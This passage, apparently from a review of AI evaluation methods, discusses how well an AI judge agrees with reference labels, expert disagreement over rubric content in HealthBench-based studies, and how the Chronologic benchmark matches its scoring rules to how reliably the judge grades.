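Rao and Callison-Burch tested an AI judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with mixed results. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with more levels, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. But weighted kappa for one of these four, how natural the reply sounded, was 0.72, higher than the kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy. With only one yes-or-no criterion, we can't tell whether the format or the subject made the difference. A language model wrote the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

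### Agreeing on verdicts but not on the rubric

These studies mostly measure whether graders apply a given rubric consistently. Two experts could agree on every verdict and still disagree about what the rubric should contain, such as whether an answer in the clinical data-dictionary task must mention the missing arthritis field. If an answer omits only that point, requiring it lowers the strict score from full marks to zero but the proportional score by just 14 points.

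Evidence on this kind of disagreement is thin. The Japanese physicians who reviewed HealthBench's adapted criteria objected to few of them, but almost never raised the same objection to the same criterion. Their objections concerned medical accuracy, unclear wording, points awarded, and requirements they wanted to split, merge or remove. Hisada and colleagues had a single specialist edit each case's criteria before the review, partly because rubrics written by several people independently can be inconsistent. Using one editor makes a rubric more coherent, but that person's priorities then largely determine what counts as a complete answer.

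Splitting a criterion can't settle such disagreements and may add new ones about how many parts to create and how much each should count. Judging by the simulated panel's votes, experts sometimes assign higher weights to the less essential criteria.

Designers can at least match the scoring rule to how well they can grade. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can write as someone would have between 1831 and 1930. It uses pass-or-fail scoring for 520 questions on which its AI judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails fewer than 5% of answers on average. For 346 harder questions, it gives partial credit by comparing the answer with several others of varying quality. Each of the 520 questions depends on one verdict, so a 5% error rate is tolerable. If a task needed 20 favourable verdicts to pass, a judge that wrongly failed 5% would pass only 36% of perfect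 answers.
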